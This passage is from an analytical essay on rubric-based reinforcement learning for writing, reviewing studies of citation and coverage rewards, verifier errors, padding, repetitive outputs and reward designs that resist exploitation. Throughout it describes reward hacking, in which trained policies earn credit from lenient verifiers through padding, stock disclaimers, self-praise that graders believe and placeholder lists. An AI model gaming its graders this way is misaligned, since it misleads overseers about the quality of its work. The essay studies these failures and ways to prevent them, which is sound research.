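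When coverage was added to the reward ($0.5G+0.5C$), the DeepSeek model made twice as many factual claims as with $G$ alone, had nearly three times the coverage, and gave almost as many fully supported answers. The same change reduced support much more for Qwen. A general bonus for more supported sentences didn't help the DeepSeek model much, perhaps because the bonus doesn't indicate which information is missing.

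Wang and colleagues prefer the reward that combines support, coverage and a judge's preference. Only this reward improved support and performance on both transfer tasks, CL-bench and creative writing, for both models relative to their untrained versions. The same method produced the rubrics for training and for the main tests, so some gain in coverage was expected. The gains on the transfer tasks are better evidence that the policy learned something more general.

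The all-or-nothing measure may also exaggerate the loss of support. If each factual sentence independently has a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with nine such sentences is fully supported 63% of the time, and one with twenty only 36%. On this rough assumption, the DeepSeek figures imply that roughly 92% of factual sentences were supported before training, 92.5% after training on $G$ alone, and 95% after training on $C$ alone. These estimates ignore differences between the test sets, but Wang and colleagues also found that the share of supported claims changed much less during Qwen's training than the other measures. Much of the apparent gain from $G$ may therefore come from making fewer claims rather than more accurate ones.

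A reward for support also can't give a model knowledge it lacks. When Qwen answered questions about people without a reference text, about 10% of its answers were fully supported before training, and fewer than 1% were after training on any of the rewards.

### The case for rewarding format

Rewarding citation format alone can be reasonable, because a well-formed citation makes a claim checkable. FACT can test a statement only if it can identify the cited source. DR Tulu cites particular snippets, so the reader can check one passage instead of a whole web page. Shao and colleagues excluded systems without traceable citations from their genetics comparison.

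Checking format also takes little compute and is useful early in training, when a policy may not yet produce output that other graders can process. The format reward stops affecting GRPO's update once every answer has correctly formatted citations.

But this defence depends on somebody checking the sources. If neither the training system nor the reader opens them, the policy is rewarded for the appearance of evidence. Citation format is also easy to fix after a report is written. To compare systems fairly, Du and colleagues converted the citations of models with search tools to one standard style and added a reference list automatically. A developer can do the same with a policy's reports, as long as each statement clearly identifies its source, and so doesn't need to reward the exact style.

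None of these projects isolates the effect of a fixed weight on citation format. That would require training otherwise identical policies with different weights on format, then comparing the support for their claims and the quality of their arguments. DR Tulu's comparison removed the whole citation reward, including the part for support, and *From Refuse to Richness* had no citations to format. The claim that rewarding citation format leads a policy to neglect its argument is therefore an inference from how the rewards work, not an experimental result.

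## What happens to the text when a model is trained on rubric scores

The most detailed experiment on how rubric scores change a model's writing used medical and science answers, not essays. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a policy's reward can rise while its answers get worse. The verifier may credit an answer with something it doesn't contain, or it may apply the rubric correctly when the rubric leaves out qualities that matter to readers.

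### Separating the verifier's errors from the rubric's

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5 policies with 7 billion parameters on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a verifier model accepted. In each field, they trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier and another with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one, and kept all other settings the same.

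The researchers chose the two verifiers by comparing several candidates' judgments with the majority vote of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The strong verifier agreed with the majority on about 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak one agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and its errors were mostly too generous. In science, it wrongly marked 19.8% of all criteria as met and 4.4% as unmet.

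The three larger models also served as reference judges. Every 25 training steps, they marked the policy's answers to 300 test prompts with the same rubrics and instructions as the verifier, so any gap between their scores and the verifier's comes from differences between the graders.

With the weak verifier, the training score rose until about the end of the run, but the reference judges' score levelled off. In medicine, the judges' score rose from 0.25 before training to 0.38 at step 250, and was 0.36 at step 450. The HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. Mahmoud and colleagues put this loss at a quarter of the gain, but their published scores imply about a fifth. With the strong verifier, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

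### Credit for things the text doesn't contain

To measure how much of the policy's progress was false, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria that the verifier had just started to accept. For criterion $k$ of prompt $i$, let $N_{i,k}$ be 1 if the verifier accepts it at the current checkpoint but didn't at the previous one, and 0 otherwise. Let $J_{i,k}$ be 1 if all three reference judges reject it. With $w_{i,k}$ as the criterion's weight,

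$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}\,J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}}$$

If the verifier newly accepts ten criteria of equal weight and all three judges reject four of them, the rate is 40%.

With the weak verifier, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. A larger policy made little difference. When policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters were trained on the medical prompts with the weak verifier, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

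The measure counts only credit the verifier has newly given since the previous checkpoint, so a rate of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the reward was false. The rate can also rise without the policy finding a new way to exploit the verifier, because once the policy has learned the criteria it can really meet, few genuine gains remain and the verifier's mistakes make up more of the new credit. The drops in the reference judges' score and on HealthBench are better evidence that the weak verifier eventually did harm.

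The rate for the strong verifier is harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues checked all the graders against human experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. The reference judges had macro-F1 scores between 79 and 81, the strong verifier about 80, and the weak one 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Because the strong verifier agreed with the experts as well as the reference judges did, some of the 15–28% may be the reference judges' errors. Still, a unanimous rejection by three models from different companies is some evidence that the verifier was wrong.

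#### Three kinds of false credit

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the verifier accepted a criterion and all three judges rejected it. For each case, GPT-5.4 wrote one sentence explaining why the verifier had failed, and a smaller model sorted these sentences into three groups. The examples below are invented for the essay on free buses.

| Error | Share of cases | Criterion | Text that the verifier wrongly accepts |
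|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | States the main objection and answers it | "Some people will say the buses are already full." |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | Explains why the school run needs more buses | "The town would need two more buses on the school run." |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | Gives the net cost of abolishing fares | "Fares bring in £400,000 a year." |

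The middle group is the most worrying for arguments. In about half of its cases, or 16.6% of the total, the text made the main claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualification. A verifier that fills in the missing reason gives an assertion the same credit as an argument. In the table's example, a careful reader could guess that the buses are full, but the writer hasn't said so.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from rubric checking in general, not from the weaknesses of one model. That seems plausible, but the classification presupposed that the verifier was wrong, and the model that described the errors was one of the judges that had rejected the criteria. Some of the "missing" reasons may have been clear enough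 to a human reader.

### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Running three large models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a measure that needs no outside judge. This measure, the self-internalization gap, compares how the policy writes with and without access to the rubric.

At each checkpoint, they put the rubric into the policy's instructions and sampled ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated how probable the policy found those answers with the rubric in view, and how probable it found the same answers without it. If $\ell^{\text{cond}}$ and $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$ are the average log-probabilities per token with and without the rubric, the gap is

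$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big(\ell^{\text{prompt}} - \ell^{\text{cond}}\big)$$

over all the sampled answers. The gap is normally negative. If the averages are −0.8 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.3, which means that a typical token is only $e^{-0.3}$, or 74%, as probable when the policy can't see the rubric. As the gap approaches zero, the policy writes more as if it knew the rubric.

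Within each run, the gap correlated with the reference judges' score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak verifier, the gap stopped improving partway through training, but the verifier's own score gave no reason to stop. In the medical run, stopping at step 250 instead of 450 would have preserved only about 0.02 of the reference judges' score, so the main benefit would have been saving almost half the computation.

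In one check on this measure, the medical policy was shown the rubric and scored 0.75 with the reference judges before any training. Without the rubric it scored 0.25, and training with the weak verifier never raised that above 0.38. The untrained model could evidently already write much of what the rubrics required, so training mainly had to teach it to guess their contents from the question.

A developer can't use the gap to detect a bad rubric, because the target is however the policy writes when it can see the rubric. If a rubric rewards padding, the gap closes as the policy learns to pad. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap kept closing until near the end of training, but when the same three judges compared the answers without a rubric, they concluded that the answers had become worse overall.

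### What the rubric leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final trained model's answers with the untrained model's on 500 medical prompts. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it, who also gave marks from 1 to 7, preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
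| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Quality fell much less with the strong verifier than with the weak one. GPT-5.4's scores for overall quality dropped by 0.95 with the strong verifier and 2.26 with the weak one in medicine, and by 0.31 and 1.65 in science. Even so, the best of the four policies won only 37.6% of comparisons with its untrained version.

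#### Presence-based and absence-based criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues favour an explanation based on what the criteria reward. A text meets a presence-based criterion by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and an absence-based criterion by avoiding a fault, such as a false claim or padding. It is fairly easy to list the facts a good answer should contain, but much harder to list every way an answer could mislead or ramble.

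A language model classified the 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts. Presence-based criteria accounted for 90.2% of the weight, absence-based criteria for 8.6%, and criteria that fit neither type for the remaining 1.2%. The division is a little rough, since "uses clear, jargon-free language" counted as presence-based, but the imbalance is too large for a few doubtful cases to matter.

| Criteria | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
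|---|---|---|---|
| Specific factual statements | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| All presence-based | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| All absence-based | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

Scores on disclaimer criteria improved more than scores on any other type, probably because one stock sentence about seeing a doctor can satisfy such a criterion. To meet a criterion that requires a specific fact, the policy must have learned the fact and must include it without seeing the rubric.

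The answers also grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. For a given prompt, versions of an answer that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer, with a correlation of 0.53, while the correlation for absence-based criteria was zero. This fits the explanation, since a policy without access to the rubric is more likely to meet presence-based criteria if it mentions everything that might be on it.

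#### How much worse the answers really were

The judges without a rubric had some reason to favor shorter answers. They were instructed to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, and to mark conciseness before giving an overall mark. These standards are reasonable for medical advice, but they gave the untrained model an advantage. Judges without such instructions might have preferred that model less often.

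The factual correctness scale also depends on the number of errors, regardless of how many claims an answer makes. An answer with one or two errors gets a 5, and one with three or four gets a 3. If 10% of claims are wrong, an answer with 10 claims has one error and an answer with 30 has three, so tripling the number of claims lowers the score by two points even though the claims are no less reliable. Something like this probably happened, because as answers to a prompt met more presence-based criteria, they contained more false claims, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed. The number of false claims still matters, since a patient may act on any one of them.

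Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics and absence-based criteria make up 22.5% of the weight. Overall quality fell by only 0.24 there, and answers grew by about two-thirds instead of nearly tripling. They suggest that the more balanced rubrics account for the smaller effect. But they tested the same policy, which had never trained on HealthBench's rubrics, so those rubrics can have affected only its rubric-based scores, not the answers themselves. The smaller drop in overall quality must come from the prompts.

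HealthBench is also a limited check, because three-quarters of its weight rewards responses for including particular content. The strong-verifier policy's higher score there suggests that training improved the policy, but a benchmark built like the training rubric can reveal a careless verifier more easily than a gap in the rubric.

### From medical answers to arguments

None of these runs trained a policy to write essays, and answers could be no longer than 2,000 tokens. Language models made all the main judgements of quality. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training set-up only once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between runs. They also didn't test their explanation directly by training a policy on the same rubrics with more weight on absence-based criteria, so the link between presence-based criteria and worse answers remains a correlation.

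There are still reasons to expect similar trouble with essays. The easiest criteria to write for the bus essay are presence-based: it states a thesis, gives the cost, mentions an objection and identifies who would lose. A policy could meet all of them with a paragraph on each, then add paragraphs on pollution, parking and the history of buses, which the rubric might also reward. Such an essay fits Shan and Shao's description of rubric exploitation as overfitting to a single estimate of what matters.

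Superfluous claims may harm an argument more than a medical answer. In a list of possible causes of chest pain, a superfluous item wastes the reader's time but leaves the other items intact. In the bus essay, the model could earn a point for adding that free fares would double the number of passengers, but this would contradict the assumption that two extra buses are enough and so invalidate the calculation.

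Adding absence-based criteria may not be enough either. Verifiers often supplied a missing reason themselves, so they might not notice that a conclusion doesn't follow if it sounds like something the figures could support.

### Training on the structure of essays

*Align to Structure* (Kim, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) shows how a reward for structure can produce the signs of an argument. The researchers trained a small Qwen2 policy with 1.5 billion parameters on about 26,000 essay prompts from an English exam, a collection of persuasive student essays and Change My View, an internet forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. They used PPO and compared two rewards.

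The surface-readability reward came from a 72-billion-parameter LLM judge. It scored each essay from 0 to 5 on logical flow, organization and the balance between points, and the reward was the average. On essays by high school students, its scores for qualities like these correlated with human scores at 0.39 to 0.47, so they accounted for at most about 22% of the variation in the human scores. Kim and colleagues considered this good enough for training.

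The discourse-structure reward used Rhetorical Structure Theory, which divides a text into short units and labels how they relate, for example as cause, contrast or elaboration. Software built a tree of these relations and counted small recurring patterns in it. A classifier then used the text and the patterns to estimate the probability that a person had written the essay, and this probability was the reward. Words that belonged to typically human patterns earned a small bonus. Both rewards penalised essays shorter than the requested length, but not longer ones.

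After training with the surface-readability reward, the essays contained more connectives, such as "therefore" and "moreover", and more headings, such as "Claim 1" and "Conclusion". Kim and colleagues also report that the arguments flowed better, but they base this on their own reading. Training with the discourse-structure reward made patterns typical of human writing more common, while training with a general-purpose reward model made them slightly rarer. The surface and discourse scores had little or no correlation, so the LLM judge could rate an essay as well organized even when it had the structure of machine-written text.

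When GPT-4o compared essays on 1,000 test prompts, it usually chose those from the models with structural training, especially the one trained with the discourse reward. Kim and colleagues used no human judges because long essays take time to assess and people mark them inconsistently. The result may therefore reflect a language model's bias toward signposts. Their test on summaries of US government reports offers some independent support. Word overlap with summaries by human experts rose from 53.2 to 55.5 with the surface reward and 55.9 with the discourse reward, but only to 53.3 with the general-purpose reward model.

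Neither reward checks whether an argument works, and the two essays that Kim and colleagues print illustrate the problem. The prompt required an argument against the claim that there is no universal right or wrong. The shorter essay is full of words like "moreover" and "however", but concedes in its conclusion that "there may be no universal right or wrong perspective". The longer one presents John Stuart Mill as a relativist who thought morality was a matter of personal choice, although Mill defended a general standard, the greatest happiness. It ends by repeating its opening sentence almost word for word, without answering the question.

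These essays show that a policy trained for flow and organization can produce an essay that has all the right connectives but contradicts its own thesis. They don't prove that the rewards damaged the policy's reasoning, because a model of this size produces weak arguments anyway, and Kim and colleagues print no essays from before training.

### The same text for every prompt

Training can also make a policy's texts more alike. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 policy on about 12,400 prompts for short stories. Their grader was a Bradley–Terry model trained on people's choices between stories, rather than a rubric. The grader's score rose throughout the 200 training steps, but the policy's score on a separate creative-writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8.

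By then, almost all the policy's stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The same team trained a policy to reply to patients in counselling conversations, and the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%.

Rewards for single texts cannot prevent a policy from repeating itself across prompts. The grader reads one story at a time, and GRPO compares it only with other stories for the same prompt. If a space theme always earns slightly more than the alternatives, training on every prompt pushes the policy towards space. One such story may be good, and as Baldo and colleagues point out, there is nothing wrong with a single reply that begins with "Okay". A reader would notice the problem only after reading many of them. Rubrics have the same weakness, since a policy could learn one outline that satisfies most essay rubrics and use it for every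 question.

There is a little evidence of this in argumentative writing. *RebuttalAgent* (2026) trained a model to write researchers' replies to peer reviewers. When rewarded only for format and quality, the model tended to produce repetitive, templated replies that kept the right structure. *RebuttalAgent* added a reward for diversity in response. The paper gives typical examples of the templated replies but does not measure how common they were.

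Sameness also has causes other than rubric training. According to *Creative Priming* (2026), models from different families often return to the same few ideas and change little but the wording. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) reports that training a model to maximize any single score commonly narrows its range of solutions. To find out what a rubric contributes, a study would have to measure how varied a policy's essays are before and after training, preferably across prompts as well as within them.

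### When rubric training improved the writing

Rubric rewards don't always make texts longer. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a policy to follow complex instructions, using 402 prompts with expert-written rubrics. On the 81 prompts held back for testing, the average answer shrank from 1,097 to 733 tokens, and the number of answers with perfect rubric scores rose from 21 to 30. But answer length showed no clear trend during training, and the training score began to fall after the third of five passes through the data. The run was short and barely changed the policy, so it shows only that training on rubric scores doesn't have to lengthen answers.

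The strongest evidence of better writing comes from *Writer-R1*, which trained policies with 4 and 8 billion parameters on a wide range of writing tasks. For each prompt, a language model wrote a rubric by proposing 15 to 20 qualities, merging them into 5 to 8, and describing several levels of performance for each. Each policy first learned to imitate high-scoring examples and then trained on the rubric scores. Unlike the policies in the medical experiment, these policies could see the rubric while they wrote, and a separate small model supplied rubrics for new requests.

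Four experts marked texts without knowing which model had written them. The smaller policy's average score rose from 0.546 to 0.708 with training, and the larger one's rose from 0.592 to 0.741. *LongWriter-Zero*, a much bigger model, scored 0.684. On a separate benchmark, the policies' texts were 23% and 18% longer after training, a much smaller increase than the near-tripling of the medical answers.

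So undeserved credit from the verifier does not fully explain the higher scores. It is less clear whether the writing also improved in ways that no rubric mentions, because the experts used the same criteria and scoring rules as the LLM judges. To detect missing criteria, the experts would have needed to say which text they preferred overall, as the judges without a rubric did in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment.

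The experts' marks also reflect the whole method, of which reinforcement learning was only one part. On WritingBench, which uses an automated grader, the smaller policy's score rose from 0.681 to 0.816 through imitation with rubrics, and to 0.863 after reinforcement learning. Training on the rubric scores added about a quarter of the total gain. Much of the rest may come from giving the policy the requirements for a good answer, which also had a large effect in the medical experiment.

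The quality of the rubrics also mattered. In a comparison run, the language model wrote each rubric in a single step. Reinforcement learning on those rubrics raised the overall WritingBench score from 0.719 to 0.766, but lowered the score for academic and engineering writing, the category closest to essays and reports, from 0.78 to 0.74. The overall average alone would not have shown this decline. With the three-step rubrics, the score for that category rose from 0.85 to 0.87.

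## Reward designs that try to make the argument decisive

Better rubrics are one remedy for a reward that favours form over argument. A developer can also change how the points add up, which criteria count at a given step, how the grader reads a text, and who checks the results. Researchers have tested several of these changes on chat, medicine and science, but hardly at all on argumentative essays.

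### Making credit for form depend on the argument

A weighted sum pays for form however weak the argument is, which is how the polished essay beat the well-argued one by 69.25 points to 64.5. One remedy is to multiply the points for form by the argument score. If $a$ is the argument score from 0 to 1, $C$ the points for argument and evidence, and $F$ the points for style, mechanics and citation format, the total becomes

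$$T = C + aF$$

The well-argued essay has $C = 46$, $F = 18.5$ and $a = 0.8$, so it scores 60.8. The polished essay has $C = 30$, $F = 39.25$ and $a = 0.5$, so it scores 49.6. Good form still raises an essay's score unless the essay has no argument.

A cap could also limit the points for form to the number earned for argument, and a gate could withhold the points for form until the argument score reaches a threshold, such as 0.6. The last column below gives the polished essay's total if the verifier scores its argument at 0.6 instead of 0.5.

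| Rule | Well-argued essay | Polished essay | Polished essay, argument scored 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 64.5 | 69.25 | 73.25 |
| Form multiplied by argument score | 60.8 | 49.6 | 57.6 |
| Form capped at the points for argument | 64.5 | 50.0 | 58.0 |
| Form counts only from 0.6 upwards | 64.5 | 30.0 | 73.25 |

All three rules put the right essay first, but they make the result depend heavily on one noisy score. With multiplication, an error of 0.1 in the polished essay's argument score moves its total by 7.9 points instead of 4. With the gate, the same error moves it by 43.25 points and puts the polished essay first again. Multiplication also increases the reward for fooling the verifier, because a stock sentence that passes for an answer to an objection earns points for argument and also increases the points the essay gets for form.

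Multiplying the form score by the argument score has no effect when the verifier gives every essay in a GRPO group the same argument score. The differences in form all shrink by the same factor, which GRPO's normalization then cancels. A gate or multiplier therefore needs a verifier that can distinguish between the arguments in a group.

*GDPO*'s finding that an easy objective should pay only when a text also meets the harder one supports the general idea. The nearest example in writing is *R²-Write*, in which Liu and colleagues trained a policy to criticize and revise its draft while reasoning, before giving its final answer. The answer reward, $R_a$, is 1 if the answer beats a reference text, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The process reward, $R_p$, is an average over the passages in which the policy criticizes its draft. A passage gets +1 if it identifies a real problem, proposes a change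 that fits the rubric and leads to that change in the final answer, and −1 otherwise. The total is

$$R = \begin{cases} \alpha R_a + (1-\alpha)R_p & \text{if } R_a > 0 \\ R_a & \text{if } R_a = 0 \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. A losing answer therefore gets no credit for well-organized reasoning. But it also escapes the penalty for bad reasoning. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, an answer that ties with the reference but contains only useless self-criticism gets −0.25, which is worse than the 0 for losing. Whenever $\alpha$ is below two-thirds, the policy can do better by losing than by tying in this way.

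The process reward raised the policy's WritingBench score from 82.22 to 83.80 and shortened its reasoning by about 20%. On research reports, recall of key points rose from 71.6% to 72.5%. These comparisons are between runs with and without the process reward, so they don't isolate the gate's effect. That would require a third run that also gives the process reward to losing answers. The gate puts the answer ahead of the reasoning process, but it doesn't put argument ahead of form, so it can't help if the judge prefers an answer for its polish.

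### Adding criteria during training

The rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment gave only 8.6% of their weight to avoiding faults. A designer could penalize more faults, but would have to think of them before the policy produces them. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from earlier work in which policies learned to praise their own answers, with sentences such as "The following advice is the most relevant", and graders often believed the praise.

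Their method, OnlineRubrics, looks for such faults as training proceeds:

1. The current policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and a control policy writes another eight. The control is either the policy before training or the policy from the previous step.
2. A language model, o3-mini, compares the answers in pairs and lists differences that the rubric doesn't yet cover.
3. It turns these differences into weighted criteria and merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
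4. The verifier scores the policy's answers on the old and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

Rezaei and colleagues give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which the rubric omits. If $g_U$ is the update direction under the true reward and $g_R$ the direction under the rubric, then

$$\|g_U - g_R\| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}\;\|w_I\|_1$$

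The first factor on the right measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters, and $\|w_I\|_1$ is the total weight of the omitted criteria. Adding an omitted criterion therefore tightens the limit on how far training can go in the wrong direction. This assumes that the criterion belongs in the true reward and that the verifier applies it correctly.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on 1,500 general prompts, each with about ten human-written criteria, and tested it on AlpacaEval.

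| Reward | Ordinary win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Judge's overall score, no rubric | 42.2% | 26.9% |
| Human rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Human rubrics plus fixed general criteria | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| Human rubrics plus criteria from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the initial policy | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% |

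Training on fixed human rubrics raised the ordinary win rate by 16.4 points, but the length-adjusted rate fell slightly, so nearly all the apparent improvement may have come from longer answers. OnlineRubrics did better on both measures, but its length-adjusted gains over the untrained policy were only 3.3 and 2.2 points, compared with ordinary gains of 24 and 25. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so chance could explain part of a two- or three-point difference.

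Several of the new criteria, such as using evidence, explaining causes and dealing with uncertainty, would help an argument. One criterion penalized "over-specification and over-enumeration", a fair description of padding. But the instructions require the model to base every new criterion on something in one of the two answers. If neither answer deals with the main objection, OnlineRubrics won't add a criterion about it. That is a serious gap for essays if the policy rarely attempts the harder parts of an argument.

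### Improving rubrics before training

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a rubric most needs to be accurate about the very best texts. Their reasoning starts from the ideal result of training with a penalty for moving away from the original policy. Suppose proxy scores for the original policy's texts are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and let $q(u)$ be the true quality of a text with proxy score $u$. After training, the expected quality is

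$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The exponential gives high-scoring texts much more influence. If $\beta$ is 0.2, the top tenth of texts by proxy score gets about 40% of the weight, and the whole bottom half gets less than 8%. So a grader that confuses a mediocre essay with a terrible one does little harm, but one that puts polished, empty essays at the top can ruin the result.

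Zhang and colleagues refine each rubric by comparing strong answers. GPT-4.1 writes a first version from the prompt. The researchers then score a pool of answers from capable models, take the two highest-scoring, and ask GPT-4.1 what distinguishes them. GPT-4.1 revises the rubric to capture that difference, and the cycle repeats.

An 8-billion-parameter policy trained with the first versions of the rubrics beat a stronger model on 31.3% of general prompts. Refining the rubrics over four rounds, using answers from several models, raised this to 39.7%. In medicine, the win rate rose from 21.7% to 34.4%, and the HealthBench score from 0.300 to 0.351. The win rates somewhat overstate the method's benefit because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged which answers won. The HealthBench gain is better evidence because physicians wrote its criteria.

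Refinement delayed over-optimization in longer runs but didn't prevent it. The rubrics also remained weak at comparing strong answers, the task they were refined for. On pairs of such answers, they agreed with GPT-4.1's preferences 40.3% of the time before refinement and at most 49.2% after it. Ties counted as errors, so agreement below 50% doesn't mean the rubrics did worse than guessing, but a tie gives GRPO nothing to learn from.

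In medicine, a language model classified 11.7% of the changes as shifting attention from superficial to substantive qualities, and 3.3% as requiring an explanation of causes. Two excellent essays, however, often differ for reasons of taste. One essay on free buses may open with the cost and another with a passenger's story, and a model asked to find the difference could wrongly make either opening a requirement.

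#### Attacking the rubric first

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for bad texts that score well instead of comparing good ones. One language model writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion in the rubric but fail the task, and names the fault. If the verifier gives the answer full marks and a separate judge, which doesn't see the rubric, confirms that the fault is real and serious, another model revises the rubric. The method, RubricArmor, keeps the revision only if the bad answer loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted revision.

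For the essay on free buses, an attacker might state the cost, name who would lose out and answer an objection, then recommend a subsidy that the town can't afford by the essay's own figures. A repaired rubric would require the recommendation to be consistent with those figures, which is closer to testing the argument than requiring the essay to mention another item.

On nine sets of paired answers, RubricArmor's rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for Chasing the Tail and 70.1% for rubrics written in one step. Accuracy was lower when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing a flawed answer (71.7%), and when it wrote answers without deliberate faults (72.8%). The improvement didn't come from longer checklists, since the rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on JudgeBench. But on JudgeBench's reasoning questions, which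 are probably the closest of the nine sets to argument, Chasing the Tail did slightly better, with 68.1% against RubricArmor's 67.1%.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues also trained policies on 2,000 prompts with each kind of rubric. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, Chasing the Tail had a higher unadjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, 40.0% against 39.6% for RubricArmor. When win rates were adjusted for length, RubricArmor had 33.6%, Chasing the Tail 31.9% and the untrained policy 28.9%. RubricArmor had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three policies, including all those adjusted for length or style.

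The same language model plays the attacker, judge, repairer and reviewer, so a fault it can't recognize will survive every round. This limitation matters more for essays than for factual questions like the paper's example, in which an answer correctly names Paris as France's capital but places it in Asia. It is harder to confirm whether an essay answers an objection adequately, and a wrong verdict could add a bad criterion to the rubric.

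### Scoring a random part of the rubric

Even a repaired rubric stays the same throughout training, so a trick that satisfies one criterion pays every time. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, make such tricks less dependable by scoring each group of answers on a random subset of the criteria. The reward is

$$r_S = \frac{\sum_{j \in S} w_j\,c_j}{\sum_{j \in S} w_j}$$

where $S$ is the subset that counts at this step, $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the text meets that criterion and 0 if not. All answers in a group share one subset, since otherwise GRPO would be comparing scores from different tests. At least three criteria always count. The change takes one line of code and no extra calls to the verifier.

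Dropout doesn't change the average direction of training much. Before GRPO's final division, dropping a fraction $f$ of the criteria simply multiplies each text's expected lead over its group by $1-f$. What changes is the noise. If $\delta_j$ is the text's lead on criterion $j$, the variance of its total lead is approximately

$$f(1-f)\sum_j w_j^2\delta_j^2$$

Two texts can both be 10 points ahead of their group, one because of a single criterion and the other because it is a point ahead on each of ten. If each criterion independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, both texts lead by 5 points on average, but the standard deviation is 5 for the first and only 1.6 for the second. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from broad improvement than from improvement on one criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as a proven explanation of their results.

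#### Measuring the damage

To detect reward hacking, Yang, Guo and colleagues had two judges score the policy's answers to a separate set of benchmark prompts every 20 steps. The judges were GPT-4o-mini, the verifier used in training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not used in training and costs at least 20 times as much per token. They also tracked the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude rejected. The sign of hacking is that one score rises while the other falls, since a judge that is always too generous would produce a constant gap.

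That happened with the full rubrics. In medicine, the outside judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the verifier's score climbed to 72%. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. The late averages below cover steps 400 to 600.

| Measure | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, half dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, half dropped |
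|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside judge's highest score | 31.2% | 31.5% | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Outside judge's late average | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Criteria wrongly accepted, late average | 40.4% | 37.2% | 37.3% | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but hardly raised the peak. Stopping the full-rubric run at its peak would have produced a better policy than the average late policy trained with dropout, by about 1 point in medicine and 10 in science. Dropout is therefore most useful when a developer can't tell when to stop training.

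The medical gain may also be due to chance. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, the average in medicine late in training was 23.2% with the full rubric and 26.2% with half of it dropped, but a second run with the same dropout setting reached only 23.1%. That three-point difference between identical set-ups is larger than the bigger policy's gain in medicine. The seven-point gain in science is more convincing, though it also comes from a single pair of runs.

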